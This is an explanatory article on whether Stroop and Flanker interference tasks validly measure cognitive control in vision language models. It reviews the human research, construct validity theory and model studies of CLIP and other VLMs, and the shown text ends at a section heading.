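# Stroop and Flanker interference in vision language models: can cognitive control tasks measure what a model can do?

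## The two tasks, the models, and what a valid test must show

The Stroop and Flanker tasks are tests from experimental psychology in which a person must respond to one feature of a stimulus and ignore another that also prompts a response. In the Stroop task, a person names the ink colour of a word that spells a colour. In the Flanker task, a person identifies a letter or symbol with other symbols on either side. People are slower and less accurate when the two features prompt different responses, and psychologists use the size of this effect to study cognitive control, the capacity to respond according to the current goal rather than the strongest habit or cue.

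Researchers have given both tasks to vision language models (VLMs), neural networks that take images and text as input and either answer in text or score how well a text fits an image. Many of these models also do worse when the features disagree. In *Machine Psychophysics*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 108 VLMs on 2,220 trials of this kind and concluded that current models may have developed a limited form of human-like executive function, a broader term that includes cognitive control. Whether an interference effect supports that conclusion depends on what the tasks measure in the people or models that take them.

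### One trial of each task

A modern Stroop trial shows one colour word in coloured ink. The participant has to name the ink colour and ignore the word, which is called the distractor. A Flanker trial shows a row of letters, and the participant responds to the middle one. In the original version, participants gave one response if the middle letter was H or K and the opposite response if it was S or C.

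| Task | Congruent (distractor suggests the right answer) | Incongruent (distractor suggests a wrong answer) | Neutral (distractor suggests no answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop, red ink | the word RED | the word BLUE | a row of x's, or a plain red square |
| Flanker, middle letter H | HHHHHHH or KKKHKKK | SSSHSSS | QJGHQJG |

The congruency effect is performance on congruent trials minus performance on incongruent trials. A participant who gets 98% of congruent trials and 80% of incongruent trials right has an effect of 18 percentage points. For response times, researchers subtract the congruent time from the incongruent time, because a longer time means worse performance. Neutral trials let researchers separate the effect into interference, which is how much a conflicting distractor worsens performance, and facilitation, which is how much an agreeing distractor improves it. Luo and colleagues'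 standard tasks had only congruent and incongruent trials, so they cannot distinguish interference from facilitation.

The original Stroop experiments looked rather different. In *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, Stroop (1935) gave students sheets of 100 items in five colours and timed each sheet with a stopwatch. No word appeared in its own colour. One hundred students took an average of 63.3 seconds to name the colours of solid squares and 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of conflicting words, which is 74% longer. In a separate experiment, seventy students read the words aloud. Conflicting ink added only 2.3 seconds to the roughly 41 seconds they took to read the same words in black, a difference Stroop considered unreliable.

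In Stroop's last experiment, which gets less attention, students practised naming the ink colour of conflicting words for eight days, and their time for 50 words fell from 49.6 to 32.8 seconds. But their time for reading words in coloured ink rose from 19.4 to 34.8 seconds, then fell to 22.0 a day later. So eight days of practice can shift the direction of the interference, which isn't a fixed property of colours and words.

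MacLeod (1991), in *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect*, repeated Stroop's two main experiments and got nearly the same times as Stroop (59.8 and 102.3 seconds for colour naming). He also noted that, contrary to a common belief, Stroop never used a congruent condition or timed single stimuli. Single-stimulus versions came in the mid-1960s, and the Stroop trials given to VLMs descend from these.

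The Flanker task comes from an experiment that Barbara and Charles Eriksen published in 1974. The target letter always appeared directly above a fixation cross, so participants knew where to look, and it had three flanking letters on each side. Participants moved a lever one way if the target was H or K and the other way if it was S or C. *Flanker Task* (Borchert, 2012), a manual for software that reconstructs the experiment, lists three spacings between letters (0.06, 0.5 and 1 degree of visual angle) and five types of flanker: the target letter itself, the other letter with the same response, a letter with the opposite response, and two sets of letters with no assigned response, one similar in shape to the target and one dissimilar.

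*Reducing the Effects of Adjacent Distractors by Narrowing Attention* (LaBerge, Brown and colleagues, 1991) reports that opposite-response flankers slowed the Eriksens' participants by about 80 milliseconds more than same-response flankers at the closest spacing, and by about 20 at the widest. Neutral letters fell in between, but they were not quite neutral. *Response competition effects in same-different judgments* (Eriksen, O'Hara and Eriksen, 1982) explains that the letter N interfered less than O beside an H but more than O beside an S, because the shapes overlap differently. The same article describes muscle recordings from a related task in which each hand responded to a different letter. With conflicting letters on the screen, the forearm of the wrong hand showed electrical activity even when the other hand gave the correct response, so the flankers had started a movement.

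### How a vision language model arrives at an answer

VLMs come in two main designs, and the difference matters for any task that depends on an instruction.

A contrastive model, of which OpenAI's CLIP (2021) is the standard example, has two networks. One turns an image I into a list of numbers f(I), and the other turns a text T into a list g(T) of the same length. The model outputs the similarity of the two lists, usually the cosine of the angle between them. Each training step takes a batch of N images with their N captions, raises the similarity of the N matching pairs, and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched pairs. To run a Stroop trial, a researcher writes one caption for each colour and takes the caption most similar to the image as the model's answer.

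Nothing in this procedure tells the model to name the ink and ignore the word. A picture of the word BLUE in red ink fits the caption "blue" because of the word and the caption "red" because of the ink. The researcher can write a fuller caption, such as "a word in red ink", but this may not help much. In *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)*, an overview from a cognitive science perspective, Trott describes evidence that contrastive models often disregard word order and spatial relations, since matching captions to images in training seldom requires either.

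A generative model does take an instruction. Typically, an image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, and a connecting layer converts those vectors into the format that a language model uses for tokens, its units of text. The language model then processes a single sequence of image and instruction tokens. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each position in the sequence with information from other positions. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a Stroop trial, "red" and "blue" are both candidates, and the software either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

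Some of the intermediate steps are known, at least for a few open models. Trott reports work by Zhi Zhang and colleagues, who blocked attention between chosen positions and checked when this damaged the answers. In early layers, information passed from the image tokens to the question tokens, and later layers formed the answer from the combined information. Trott also describes a July 2025 preprint from Ellie Pavlick's laboratory, in which researchers gave VLMs an image with a contradictory caption and asked about one of the two. Models tended to report one source over the other, and which source this was varied by model. The researchers found two types of attention head, the units that carry out attention, behind this behaviour. Router heads strengthened whichever source the question asked about, while promotion heads strengthened the same source regardless of the question.

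That experiment set a caption against a picture, whereas in a Stroop image the word and the ink colour reach the model through the same image tokens. Still, it illustrates two ways to get a conflict trial right. A model with strong promotion heads for visual content could consistently name the ink colour even if the instruction had no effect.

### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between the people or models tested, rather than from measurement noise. If a set of models ranked in a quite different order on a new batch of images, the score would be too unreliable for ranking them, even if the average effect were large. Construct validity is how well evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the ability it is named for. A Stroop score could be highly reliable and still measure how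 well a model reads rather than its cognitive control.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) made the term construct validity standard. It defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people that is reflected in test performance. A construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the set of laws that link it to other constructs and, at some point, to things one can observe. As an example, the paper imagines a test X that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If X is used only to predict sweating, the correlation needs no interpretation. If someone calls X a measure of anxiety proneness, other explanations, such as academic ambition, have to be considered. The anxiety interpretation would be supported if X also correlated .68 with an established anxiety scale and .45 with fraternity brothers'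 ratings of tenseness, and barely correlated with vocational aims.

Besides correlations, they recommend looking at how people go about the test. If errors on a mathematics test come mainly from students misreading the questions, a low score isn't good evidence of weak mathematics. When a prediction fails, they allow for three explanations: the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor test of either. But they hold that anyone who wants to use the test needs evidence that it measures the construct.

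Cronbach and Meehl write that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," and for VLMs this is probably the most important sentence in their article. Ninety years of experiments bear on the inference from a person's Stroop score to that person's cognitive control. Inferring a VLM's cognitive control from its score needs separate validation, because the network of laws behind the human inference consists of facts about humans.

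*Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, a study of computer-generated test items, summarises Susan Embretson's 1983 distinction between construct representation and nomothetic span. Construct representation concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge used to solve an item. Researchers study it by changing features of the items and checking whether difficulty changes as the theory predicts. Nomothetic span concerns how test takers' scores relate to other measures. A process used to solve the items may not explain why scores differ. If a hundred VLMs all resolved conflict by the same mechanism, equally strong in each, but differed in how well they read distorted letters, the mechanism would be part of the correct account of every trial but would explain none of the differences between the models' scores.

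Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) take a stricter view in *The concept of validity*. They consider a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. They argue that validation research should study the processes that lead from the attribute to the score, rather than correlations with other attributes.

The disagreement with Cronbach and Meehl is partly about philosophy of science, but it also affects what counts as evidence of control in VLMs. A researcher who follows their 1955 article could argue for control from a sufficiently rich pattern of confirmed predictions. On the causal view, that pattern is at best indirect evidence, and researchers must still show that something in the model deserves to be called control and that it affects the score. This standard is very demanding with people but less so with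 open VLMs, because researchers can block or alter internal components and rerun the same trial, as in the experiments Trott describes.

### What researchers conclude from an interference effect

Papers on VLMs use interference effects to support three claims that differ greatly in strength. The influence claim is that the distractor affects the answer. The comparison claim is that one model has more cognitive control than another. The regulation claim is that a model resolves conflict by goal-directed regulation, meaning that some process inside the model uses the current instruction to select which feature determines the answer. Luo and colleagues make all three claims. They report higher accuracy on congruent than on incongruent trials in every standard task, "robust individual differences" between models, and a general control mechanism that works across tasks.

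The influence claim needs the least evidence. A researcher holds the target and the instruction constant, varies the distractor, and checks whether the answers change. One model and enough trials will do, and the errors should lean towards the answer that the distractor suggests. The instruction also has to be clear. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested generative models on 100 Stroop images, 90 of them incongruent, with the question "What color is the word in this image?" The wording was deliberately open to two readings, the colour of the ink or the colour that the word names. Most models gave the written word, and one, Kosmos-2, never reported the ink. These answers may show interference, or they may be legitimate answers to the second reading, as with Cronbach and Meehl's misread mathematics test. The effect persisted under other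 prompts, though its size depended on how specific they were.

*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) told 13 open models to name the ink color and added, "Do not read what the words say." An error after that instruction is much harder to attribute to a misunderstanding of the task. Contrastive models receive no such instruction, so a preference for the word over the ink can show that the word influences them, but it is hardly a failure to follow a goal.

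The comparison claim requires reliable scores and evidence that the differences between models come from control and not from vision, reading or a habit of choosing the left-hand option. The same problem arises in research on children with reading difficulties, who show more Stroop interference than other children their age. The Stroop score alone could not show whether this reflects a general weakness in handling interference or only the reading problem, so Wang and Gathercole, in *Interference control in children with reading difficulties*, also gave the children a conflict task without words.

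Cronbach and Meehl point out that if theory defines a construct as independent of some other ability, and a test of that construct correlates r with the ability, then at least r² of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to the construct. In their example, a creativity test correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, so at least 16% of the variance is irrelevant. Similarly, if VLMs' Stroop scores correlated .70 with their accuracy at plain colour naming, about half of the reliable variance in those scores would reflect something other than control, provided control is defined as independent of colour vision.

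Differences between models are the wrong kind of evidence for the regulation claim. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, make this argument about people: a measurement model of differences between individuals doesn't by itself support causal conclusions about processes within an individual. Such conclusions require an explicit model of those processes. For a VLM, that means evidence about construct representation. If the image stays the same and the instruction changes from "name the ink" to "read the word", the answer should change to match. Regulation should also leave traces that a fixed preference wouldn't, such as an adjustment after a difficult trial, or internal components that act like router heads and whose removal brings the interference back. A congruency effect alone provides none of this evidence and, if anything, reflects occasions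 when regulation failed.

### The problem of sign

A large congruency effect is supposed to indicate weak control. A small effect may indicate strong control, but it may equally mean that the model never processed the distractor.

A simple model makes the ambiguity explicit. Suppose a VLM names the ink perfectly unless the word gets in the way. Let p be the share of incongruent trials on which the word is processed far enough to suggest an answer, and c the share of those trials on which the ink colour prevails anyway. Accuracy is then 1 on congruent trials and 1 − p(1 − c) on incongruent ones, so

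congruency effect = p(1 − c).

A model that processes every word and overcomes its interference nine times in ten (p = 1, c = 0.9) has an effect of 10 percentage points. A model that processes only one word in ten and never overcomes its interference (p = 0.1, c = 0) has the same effect. Only c could be called control, and more trials of the same kind cannot separate it from p.

Young children are a standard example of a low p. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) recounts that children who cannot yet read show little Stroop interference, and that the interference grows as reading becomes automatic. Nobody takes this as evidence that children who can't read have excellent cognitive control. In *Color–object interference in young children*, Prevor and Diamond (2005) replaced the words with drawings of familiar objects, which the children could process. Some objects were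 in their usual colour (an orange carrot) and others in the wrong colour (a green carrot), while objects with no typical colour were given an arbitrary one (a red book). Children between three and a half and six and a half showed a Stroop effect with these drawings.

The Flanker task has the same requirement. Papadaki, Chakravarthi and Andersen state in *Distinct Spatial Patterns of Flanker Interference Differentiate Visual Crowding From Flanker Compatibility* that the participant's visual system must identify both the target and the flankers, though not necessarily consciously, or there is no conflict to measure.

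Luo and colleagues note that a model biased towards colour might bypass the interference in a standard Stroop task. Partly for this reason, they added "squared" versions, in which the response options also contain a conflict. In the Stroop version, the model must pick the option whose word names the target's ink colour, so it has to read. *What Color Is the Text?* (2025) similarly does not treat improving scores on colour benchmarks as proof that models have mastered interference. Its test puts the question inside the image, so a model must read some of the text to know what to do.

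Low accuracy can also produce a congruency effect of zero. On the standard tasks, Luo and colleagues found that some models were at chance, some were impaired by conflict and some were nearly perfect. A model that guesses between two options gets half of the congruent and incongruent trials right, so its congruency effect is about zero, like that of a nearly perfect model. Overall accuracy can identify models that guess, but not a model that sees colours well and can't read.

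The value of p can also be low because someone used attention well, and the formula doesn't show this. LaBerge and colleagues had people identify a digit immediately before the target letter and in the same place. The more briefly the digit appeared, the more narrowly people had to focus, and the less the flankers affected their response to the letter. The effect was smallest when the digit lasted 83 milliseconds, and it virtually disappeared in a later experiment with slightly wider spacing. These participants could identify the flanking letters in other circumstances. They kept them out because doing so helped them with the task, and many psychologists would call that control too, only applied earlier. A child who can't read and an adult who has narrowed attention to one letter may therefore both show no interference. Asking a VLM to read the word in the same image would at least show whether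 it can read the word. It is harder to establish whether the model processed the word while naming the ink. That would take a measurement of the wrong answer as it forms, closer to the Eriksens' muscle recordings.

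## What produces the congruency effect in people

The formula p(1 − c) does not explain why people process a word they weren't asked to read, or what usually prevents it from determining their answer. In his 1991 review, MacLeod listed 18 reliable findings that any theory of the Stroop effect would have to explain. He treated two theories as the main candidates, one that people read words faster than they name colours and the other that reading is automatic.

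According to the speed theory, the word reaches the response stage first and the colour then has to displace it. If speed alone caused the interference, giving the colour a head start should reverse the effect. *On the Control of Automatic Processes* (Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland, 1990) cites an experiment in which Glaser and Glaser showed a colour patch up to 400 milliseconds before the word, and the patch still didn't slow down reading. *Interdimensional interference in the Stroop effect* (MacLeod and MacDonald) describes the opposite test, in which Dunbar and MacLeod turned the words upside down and back to front. This made reading considerably slower than colour naming, yet the words interfered with colour naming as much as usual.

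The automaticity theory divides mental processes into automatic ones, which run without attention, and controlled ones, which need it. On this account, reading is automatic and colour naming is controlled, so words interfere with colour naming but colours don't interfere with reading. Cohen and colleagues kept the idea that practice matters but dropped the division. They built a small neural network in which reading and colour naming work the same way and differ only in strength.

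### A network with two pathways

The network has one pathway for words and one for ink colours. Each pathway has an input unit for each word or colour and a layer of intermediate units, and both end at the same two response units, "red" and "green". Two more units represent the two tasks, naming the colour and reading the word.

Training determines the strength of each pathway. Cohen and colleagues presented every word in every round of training but each colour with a probability of 0.1, so the network was trained about ten times as much on reading words as on naming colours. They never presented a word and a colour together during training. Afterward, the connection from the input unit for the word RED to its intermediate unit had a strength of 2.63, compared with 2.20 for the matching connection for the colour red. The connections from the intermediate units to the responses were also stronger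 in the word pathway.

An intermediate unit adds up its inputs to a total x, and its activation is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−x). This curve is steep around x = 0 and nearly flat where x is very negative, so a unit that starts at a very negative value barely responds to input. All intermediate units start at about −4. When the colour-naming unit is on, it adds 4 to the total of every intermediate unit in the colour pathway, which moves them to the steep part of the curve. The word units stay at about −4, where they still respond weakly.

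Cohen and colleagues calculate this for the word RED. With no support from the task, its unit receives 2.63 − 4 = −1.37 and reaches an activation of 0.20. When the task is reading, the unit for red ink receives 2.20 − 4 = −1.80 and reaches only 0.14. The stronger connections further along widen this gap. In the simulation, words clearly slowed colour naming, while colours had almost no effect on reading.

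Response times come from a final stage in which a noisy counter for each response collects evidence until one counter reaches a threshold. A conflicting word adds evidence for the wrong response and delays the right one.

Control in this network only changes how responsive a pathway is. The task unit connects equally to all the units in its pathway, so it carries no information about the correct colour, and no part of the network detects or resolves a conflict. Cohen and colleagues don't explain where the task signal comes from. They assume that another module has read and understood the instructions. Showing that a VLM does this is a large part of establishing the regulation claim.

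### One effect, two causes

Cohen and colleagues varied one setting between simulations, the starting value of the pathway that the task doesn't call for. This value represents how well people filter out the distractor. It was −4.0 for words in coloured ink and −4.9 for an experiment that showed the word and the colour in different places, where filtering is easier.

We can use these values to work through an example by hand if we replace the noisy counters with a simpler rule, in which accuracy is the logistic function of four times the total support for the right answer. The colour contributes 0.90, the activation of its unit when the task unit is on. The word adds its own activation to this on congruent trials, subtracts it on incongruent trials, and contributes nothing on neutral trials.

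| Case | Word connection | Starting value of word units | Word activation | Congruent | Neutral | Incongruent | Congruency effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 2.63 | −4.9 | 0.09 | 98.2% | 97.3% | 96.2% | 2.0 points |
| Stronger word pathway | 3.53 | −4.9 | 0.20 | 98.8% | 97.3% | 94.2% | 4.6 points |
| Weaker task signal | 2.63 | −4.0 | 0.20 | 98.8% | 97.3% | 94.2% | 4.6 points |

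A stronger word pathway and a weaker task signal give identical results on all three kinds of trial, because the calculation uses only the sum of the connection and the starting value.

A reading test could in principle detect the stronger word-reading pathway. When the task is to read words in black ink, accuracy is 98.0% with the stronger pathway and 97.7% with the ordinary one. Both scores are close to the ceiling, so the difference of 0.3 points is far smaller than the 2.6 points that the same change in strength added to the congruency effect. Two VLMs that read isolated colour words almost perfectly could therefore still differ a good deal in how strongly those words compete with the ink colour.

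In the example, weakening the task signal only lets more of the word through. A weaker signal may also give the colour pathway less support. When Cohen and colleagues reduced the task unit's activity in their network, responses slowed even without conflict, and colour naming was affected more than reading. Colour naming also needed more support from the task when the competing pathway was strong than when it was weak. The amount of control a trial requires therefore depends on how strongly the distractor competes, so two people with the same task signal can show different effects.

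### Reversing the interference through practice

If strength comes from practice, practice should be able to change which feature interferes with which. MacLeod and Dunbar tested this in 1988 with material nobody had practised. They taught people a colour name for each of four arbitrary shapes, which were white during training. In the tests, the shapes appeared in colours that matched or contradicted their names, and people named either the shape or the colour. Cohen and colleagues report the results at three points in training.

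| Practice on shape naming | Effect of colours on naming shapes | Effect of shapes on naming colours |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (72 trials per shape) | interference and facilitation | none |
| Day 5 (504 trials per shape) | interference and facilitation | interference |
| Day 20 (2,520 trials per shape) | much smaller than before | large interference, slight facilitation |

On the first day, colour naming behaved as reading does in an ordinary Stroop task. It was the faster process, and it interfered with the other one without suffering interference itself. By the twentieth day, colour naming did suffer interference, although the task had not changed. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed division into automatic and controlled processes. *Does a non-practiced cognitive automatism withstand the test of time* (2023) cites the experiment as one of the few to show that a newly learned habit persists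 after a period without practice.

The network reproduced the reversal after Cohen and colleagues added a third pathway for shapes and trained it for the same number of trials. It matched people less closely in the middle of the experiment, on day 5, when they showed substantial interference in both directions and the network showed little in either. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this misfit and suggest that some factor outside the model affects the results when two processes are about equally strong.

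Strength probably depends on more than practice. Protopapas and Markatou (2011), in *Asymmetry in Stroop Interference Arising from Naming Practice*, taught 28 Greek adults to respond with unfamiliar syllables to three colours and to three Chinese characters, which were just shapes to them. One group practised the characters for two days and then the colours for ten, while the other practised the colours for two days and then the characters for ten. After ten days with the characters, a conflicting character slowed colour naming by about 10% compared with neutral trials, whereas after ten days with the colours, a conflicting colour slowed character naming by only about 5%. If only practice mattered, the two effects should have been equal. Yet on neutral trials, the two groups were about equally fast at the feature they had practised most. Protopapas and Markatou suggest that shapes have some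 built-in advantage over colours when people learn names for them, and that reading may benefit from it.

In a later training study by MacLeod, five or ten days of colour-naming practice reduced Stroop interference but didn't make the colours interfere with reading. Twenty days of practice had reversed the relative strength of two weak habits in the 1988 study, but reading is a much stronger habit because people practise it for a lifetime.

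According to *Stroop interference depends also on the level of automaticity* (2019), researchers usually describe interference as rising and then falling as reading skill improves (an inverted U), though such studies are hard to interpret because children who read better also tend to be older. A VLM that reads better than another may therefore show more or less interference, even if both have the same capacity for control.

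### Salience and correlation

Some psychologists think control has little to do with the effect. *Reclaiming the Stroop Effect Back From Control to Input-Driven Attention and Perception* (Algom and Chajut, 2019) argues that the size of the effect depends on two properties of the stimuli, and that these properties make people attend to the word.

One factor is relative salience, or how easily people can tell the words apart compared with how easily they can tell the colours apart. In most experiments the words have the advantage. Stroop's students read black words much faster than they named plain colours, so the words had an advantage even without any conflict. Algom and Chajut cite a series of experiments that adjusted the fonts and colours slightly, without making either hard to identify. When the words and colours were equally easy to tell apart, the Stroop effect collapsed. When the colours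 were easier, they interfered with reading more than the words interfered with colour naming. The number of incongruent trials was the same throughout.

The other property is the correlation between words and colours across trials. A typical experiment combines four words with four colours, which gives four congruent pairs and twelve incongruent ones. To get equal numbers of congruent and incongruent trials, say 36 of each, the experimenter shows each congruent pair nine times and each incongruent pair three times. The word RED then appears on 18 trials, nine of them in red ink. Someone who guesses that the ink matches the word will be right 50% of the time, compared with 25% if words and colours were paired at random. This gives people a reason to attend to the supposedly irrelevant word.

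Melara and Algom (2003) collected 35 published results and found that the size of the Stroop effect correlated .78 with the difference in baseline salience and .69 with the word-colour correlation built into the design. Algom and Chajut square these correlations to get the share of variance each factor explains, about 61% and 48%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the two factors must overlap, and neither share can be treated as that factor's separate contribution. The figures also describe differences between experiments, so they don't explain why one person shows a larger effect than another in the same experiment.

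The .78 correlation for salience is also hard to interpret, because Melara and Algom measured salience by how well people read words and named colours separately, and practice improves that too. Cohen and colleagues' network, which uses strength in place of salience, would predict roughly the same correlation. Experiments that changed only the fonts and colours are better evidence for salience, since participants' reading history was the same in every condition. However, Dunbar and MacLeod's upside-down words are evidence against it, because they took longer to read than their colours took to name and still interfered at full strength.

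Salience matters directly for VLMs because print size and colour choice may change the effect in any model. The correlation across trials matters less, because a model with fixed weights that receives each image in a separate conversation cannot learn that RED usually appears in red. It could learn this if the researcher puts many trials into one conversation or trains the model on them.

### The reply from control theorists

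Control theorists point to the fact that the Stroop effect shrinks when most trials in a list are incongruent. Bugg (2012) explains this as control at the level of the whole list: the words cause conflict on most trials, so people direct attention away from them. Algom and Chajut prefer an explanation by James Schmidt, in which people learn which response goes with which word. In an experiment with two colours and 75% incongruent trials, the word GREEN is in red ink three times out of four, so it becomes a good cue for the response "red". Incongruent trials get easier and congruent trials harder without any change in control. Spinelli (2023) notes that control accounts make no claim about such correlations, whereas input-driven accounts do, and this gives researchers something to test. (The same two camps disagree about conflict adaptation, the smaller effect after an incongruent trial.)

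A control theorist can also accept all the claims about salience and correlation and still hold that control plays a role. Algom and Chajut expect this reply and answer that control is a superfluous assumption if the stimuli already explain the results. But they concede that people follow the instruction to name the colour, that Cohen and colleagues' network has task units for this purpose, and that in a 1997 experiment by Bauer and Besner, people's mental set changed the outcome even though the stimuli and responses were the same.

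That concession matters more than Algom and Chajut allow. Salience may explain which feature has the advantage, but the same person can look at BLUE in red ink and either read the word or name the ink, depending on the instruction. Some process must make the answer follow the instruction. LibreTexts' *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing*, a textbook chapter, describes this process as top-down support for the weaker colour pathway. *Goal-referenced selection of verbal action* (Roelofs, 2003) builds explicit goals into a model of word production and reproduces 16 classic sets of results. The input-driven account is therefore strongest in explaining the size of the effect, while the case for control rests on people's ability to name the ink at all.

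### Where the conflict arises

A distractor can conflict with the target in its visual form, in its meaning or in the response it calls for. The Eriksens' flanker task separates conflict in form from conflict in response, because a flanker could be a different letter from the target and still call for the same response.

In a picture-naming experiment by Dunbar, which Cohen and colleagues simulated, people named five animals while ignoring a word printed on the picture. They took 657 milliseconds on control trials, 748 when the word was an animal outside the set of five (such as GOAT), and 781 when it was one of the other possible answers (such as BEAR). About 91 of the 124 milliseconds of interference remained when the word was never a correct response in the experiment, so competition between the permitted answers accounts for only part of the effect.

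The share of the remaining effect that researchers attribute to meaning depends on the neutral condition they use. A row of x's contains no word, whereas TABLE in red ink contains a word that doesn't name a colour. Comparing the two shows how much the presence of any word interferes with naming the ink colour.

Cohen and colleagues report that interference typically slows responses by about 100 milliseconds relative to neutral trials, while facilitation speeds them by only 20 to 50. Their network produces this imbalance because the logistic curve flattens near the top, so extra support raises the output less than the same amount of opposition lowers it. In the worked example, a word activation of 0.20 likewise adds 1.5 points on congruent trials and subtracts 3.1 on incongruent ones.

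MacLeod and MacDonald doubt that a congruent word helps people name the ink color. On a congruent trial, a person who reads the word by mistake still gives the right answer, and gives it quickly, so nobody can detect the error. In their experiments with bilinguals, RED in red ink sped up the response "red", but ROUGE in red ink slowed it down, although its meaning matched the ink. Only the word that gave the correct response when read aloud produced a benefit. A VLM that sometimes reads the word instead of naming the ink would likewise get credit it hadn't earned on congruent trials.

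### Why the Flanker task is different

Reading habit explains little about Flanker interference. The target and the flankers are both letters, and people learn the lever responses for all of them in the same session. More practice at recognising letters would strengthen the processing of both target and flankers. The target differs from the flankers in its position, so the task signal has to select a location.

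Algom and Chajut draw the same contrast. In a Stroop stimulus, the word and the colour occupy one location, so people must separate them mentally. In a Flanker display, people can separate the target from the distractors by location. This is why the Eriksens found a smaller effect with wider spacing, and LaBerge and colleagues nearly abolished the effect by narrowing people's attention. Spatial separation can also reduce Stroop interference. Cohen and colleagues note that interference is sometimes more than twice as large when the word is coloured as when the word and the colour appear in different places. A person or model could be good at selecting a location and poor at selecting a feature, so the two tasks may rank people or models differently.

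### Separating pathway strength from control

A congruency effect shows that the distractor reached some stage of processing where it could affect the answer. Its size reflects the strength of the two pathways together with the strength of the task signal. To pull these apart, a researcher has to change one and hold the other as steady as possible:

- Test each feature alone, with coloured x's and with words in black. A stronger word pathway improves reading, and a weak colour-naming signal can worsen colour naming even without conflict. The tests must be hard enough to avoid the ceiling.
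- Keep the instruction and change the salience, with smaller print or more distinct colours. Any change in the effect then comes from the input.
- Train one feature and test again, as MacLeod and Dunbar did with shapes.
- Pair words and colours at random, which in a four-colour design means 25% congruent trials, so that the word doesn't predict the ink.
- Use distractors that are never a correct answer, or that share the target's response, to find out how much of the conflict concerns the response.
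- In the Flanker task, vary the spacing while checking that the flankers remain legible.
- Keep the images and change the instruction. The pathways stay as they were, so a change in the answers has to come from the task signal.

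## Building the task so that simpler failures are ruled out

Psychologists rarely need to check whether a volunteer can see red, read BLUE or find the middle letter in a row of seven. A VLM may lack any of these abilities and will usually answer anyway, and a wrong answer doesn't show which ability was missing. The researcher therefore has to build these checks into the experiment. The steps below are in this order because a failure at an early step makes the later results hard to interpret.

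| Step | What the researcher does | Rival explanation it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parts alone | Ask for the colour of plain patches, for words in black ink, and for the middle one of several unrelated symbols | The model can't see the colour, read the word or find the target |
| 2. Neutral stimuli | Show coloured rows of x's, nonwords, and words that name no colour | Letters of any kind disturb colour naming |
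| 3. Reversed instruction | Keep the images and ask for the word instead of the ink | The model reports the same feature whatever the question |
| 4. Several wordings | Ask for the ink in many different ways | One unlucky prompt caused the failure |
| 5. Several renderings | Vary font, size and contrast | The result belongs to one style of image |
| 6. Balance | Use each colour equally often as word and as ink, and put the right answer in each position equally often | The model favours certain colour names or answer positions |

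### Colour naming and reading, one at a time

Soon after CLIP appeared, researchers noticed text bias, a model's tendency to answer from the written words in an image over its other visual content. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described units in CLIP that respond to a concept both as a picture and as written text. According to OpenAI's summary, one unit responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and the researchers used this to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. They also gave CLIP a Stroop-style test, with captions of the form "My favorite word, written in the color ___".

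*Color in Visual-Language Models* (Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell, 2025) repeated the Stroop test on a much larger scale, after first checking whether CLIP could name colours at all. The check used 440,000 images of a plain shape on a plain background, with captions such as "The color of the object is ___". CLIP chose the shape's colour 83% of the time when both shape and background had a hue, and 93% when only the background was black, white or grey. But when only the shape was black, white or grey, CLIP was right less than 1% of the time and nearly always chose the background colour.

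They then showed CLIP incongruent colour words on a white background. It gave the ink colour on 16.7% of the images and the written word on 81.1%. Poor colour vision can't explain most of these errors, because CLIP had named the colours of shapes well. It could explain some of the errors on black and grey ink, so anyone who tests CLIP should report those inks separately. With a coloured background, ink answers fell to 2.35% and word answers to 59.5%, while 38% of answers named the background, a second distractor that the classic task doesn't have.

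Arias and colleagues also compared five captions on the images with coloured backgrounds. The share of word answers ranged from 60% to 85% (61% with the 2021 wording), and ink answers never exceeded 2.4%.

### One hundred Stroop images

*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models*, by Nurbüke Teker and colleagues, has the most thorough set of checks so far. They printed each of ten colour words in ten inks, giving 10 congruent and 90 incongruent images. For the contrastive models, CLIP and the newer SigLIP-2, they wrote one set of captions about the word ("The text says RED") and one about the ink ("The text is written in red color"). These models take no instructions, so switching between the caption sets is about as close as one can get to reversing the instruction.

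| | CLIP | SigLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent images, either set of captions | 100% | 100% |
| Incongruent images, captions about the word | 97.8% | 100% |
| Incongruent images, captions about the ink | 20.0% | 5.6% |

A model that could not distinguish the ink colours would score about 10% by guessing among the ten options. SigLIP-2 scored below that on ink colour, so the word must have drawn its answers away from the ink.

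The balanced design is a strength. Each colour appears ten times as a word and ten times as ink, so a bias toward answering "red" helps equally on congruent and incongruent images, and the word gives no clue to the ink. But only ten images are congruent, so one mistake changes that score by ten points, and even a perfect score is statistically compatible with a true accuracy of 69% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). Teker and colleagues also tested CLIP on 23,338 images with varied backgrounds and tones and got similar results, 99.5% for words and 15.9% for ink. All the additional images were incongruent, however, so the congruent score is still based on ten images.

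Ten congruent images are probably enough to show an effect in CLIP, where the gap is 80 points, but they can't establish whether there is a congruency effect in a model that gets 97% of incongruent images right. A researcher can easily add more by rendering every congruent pair in dozens of fonts and positions. A VLM that sees each image in a separate conversation can't learn anything from the extra congruent trials.

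### What nonwords reveal about CLIP

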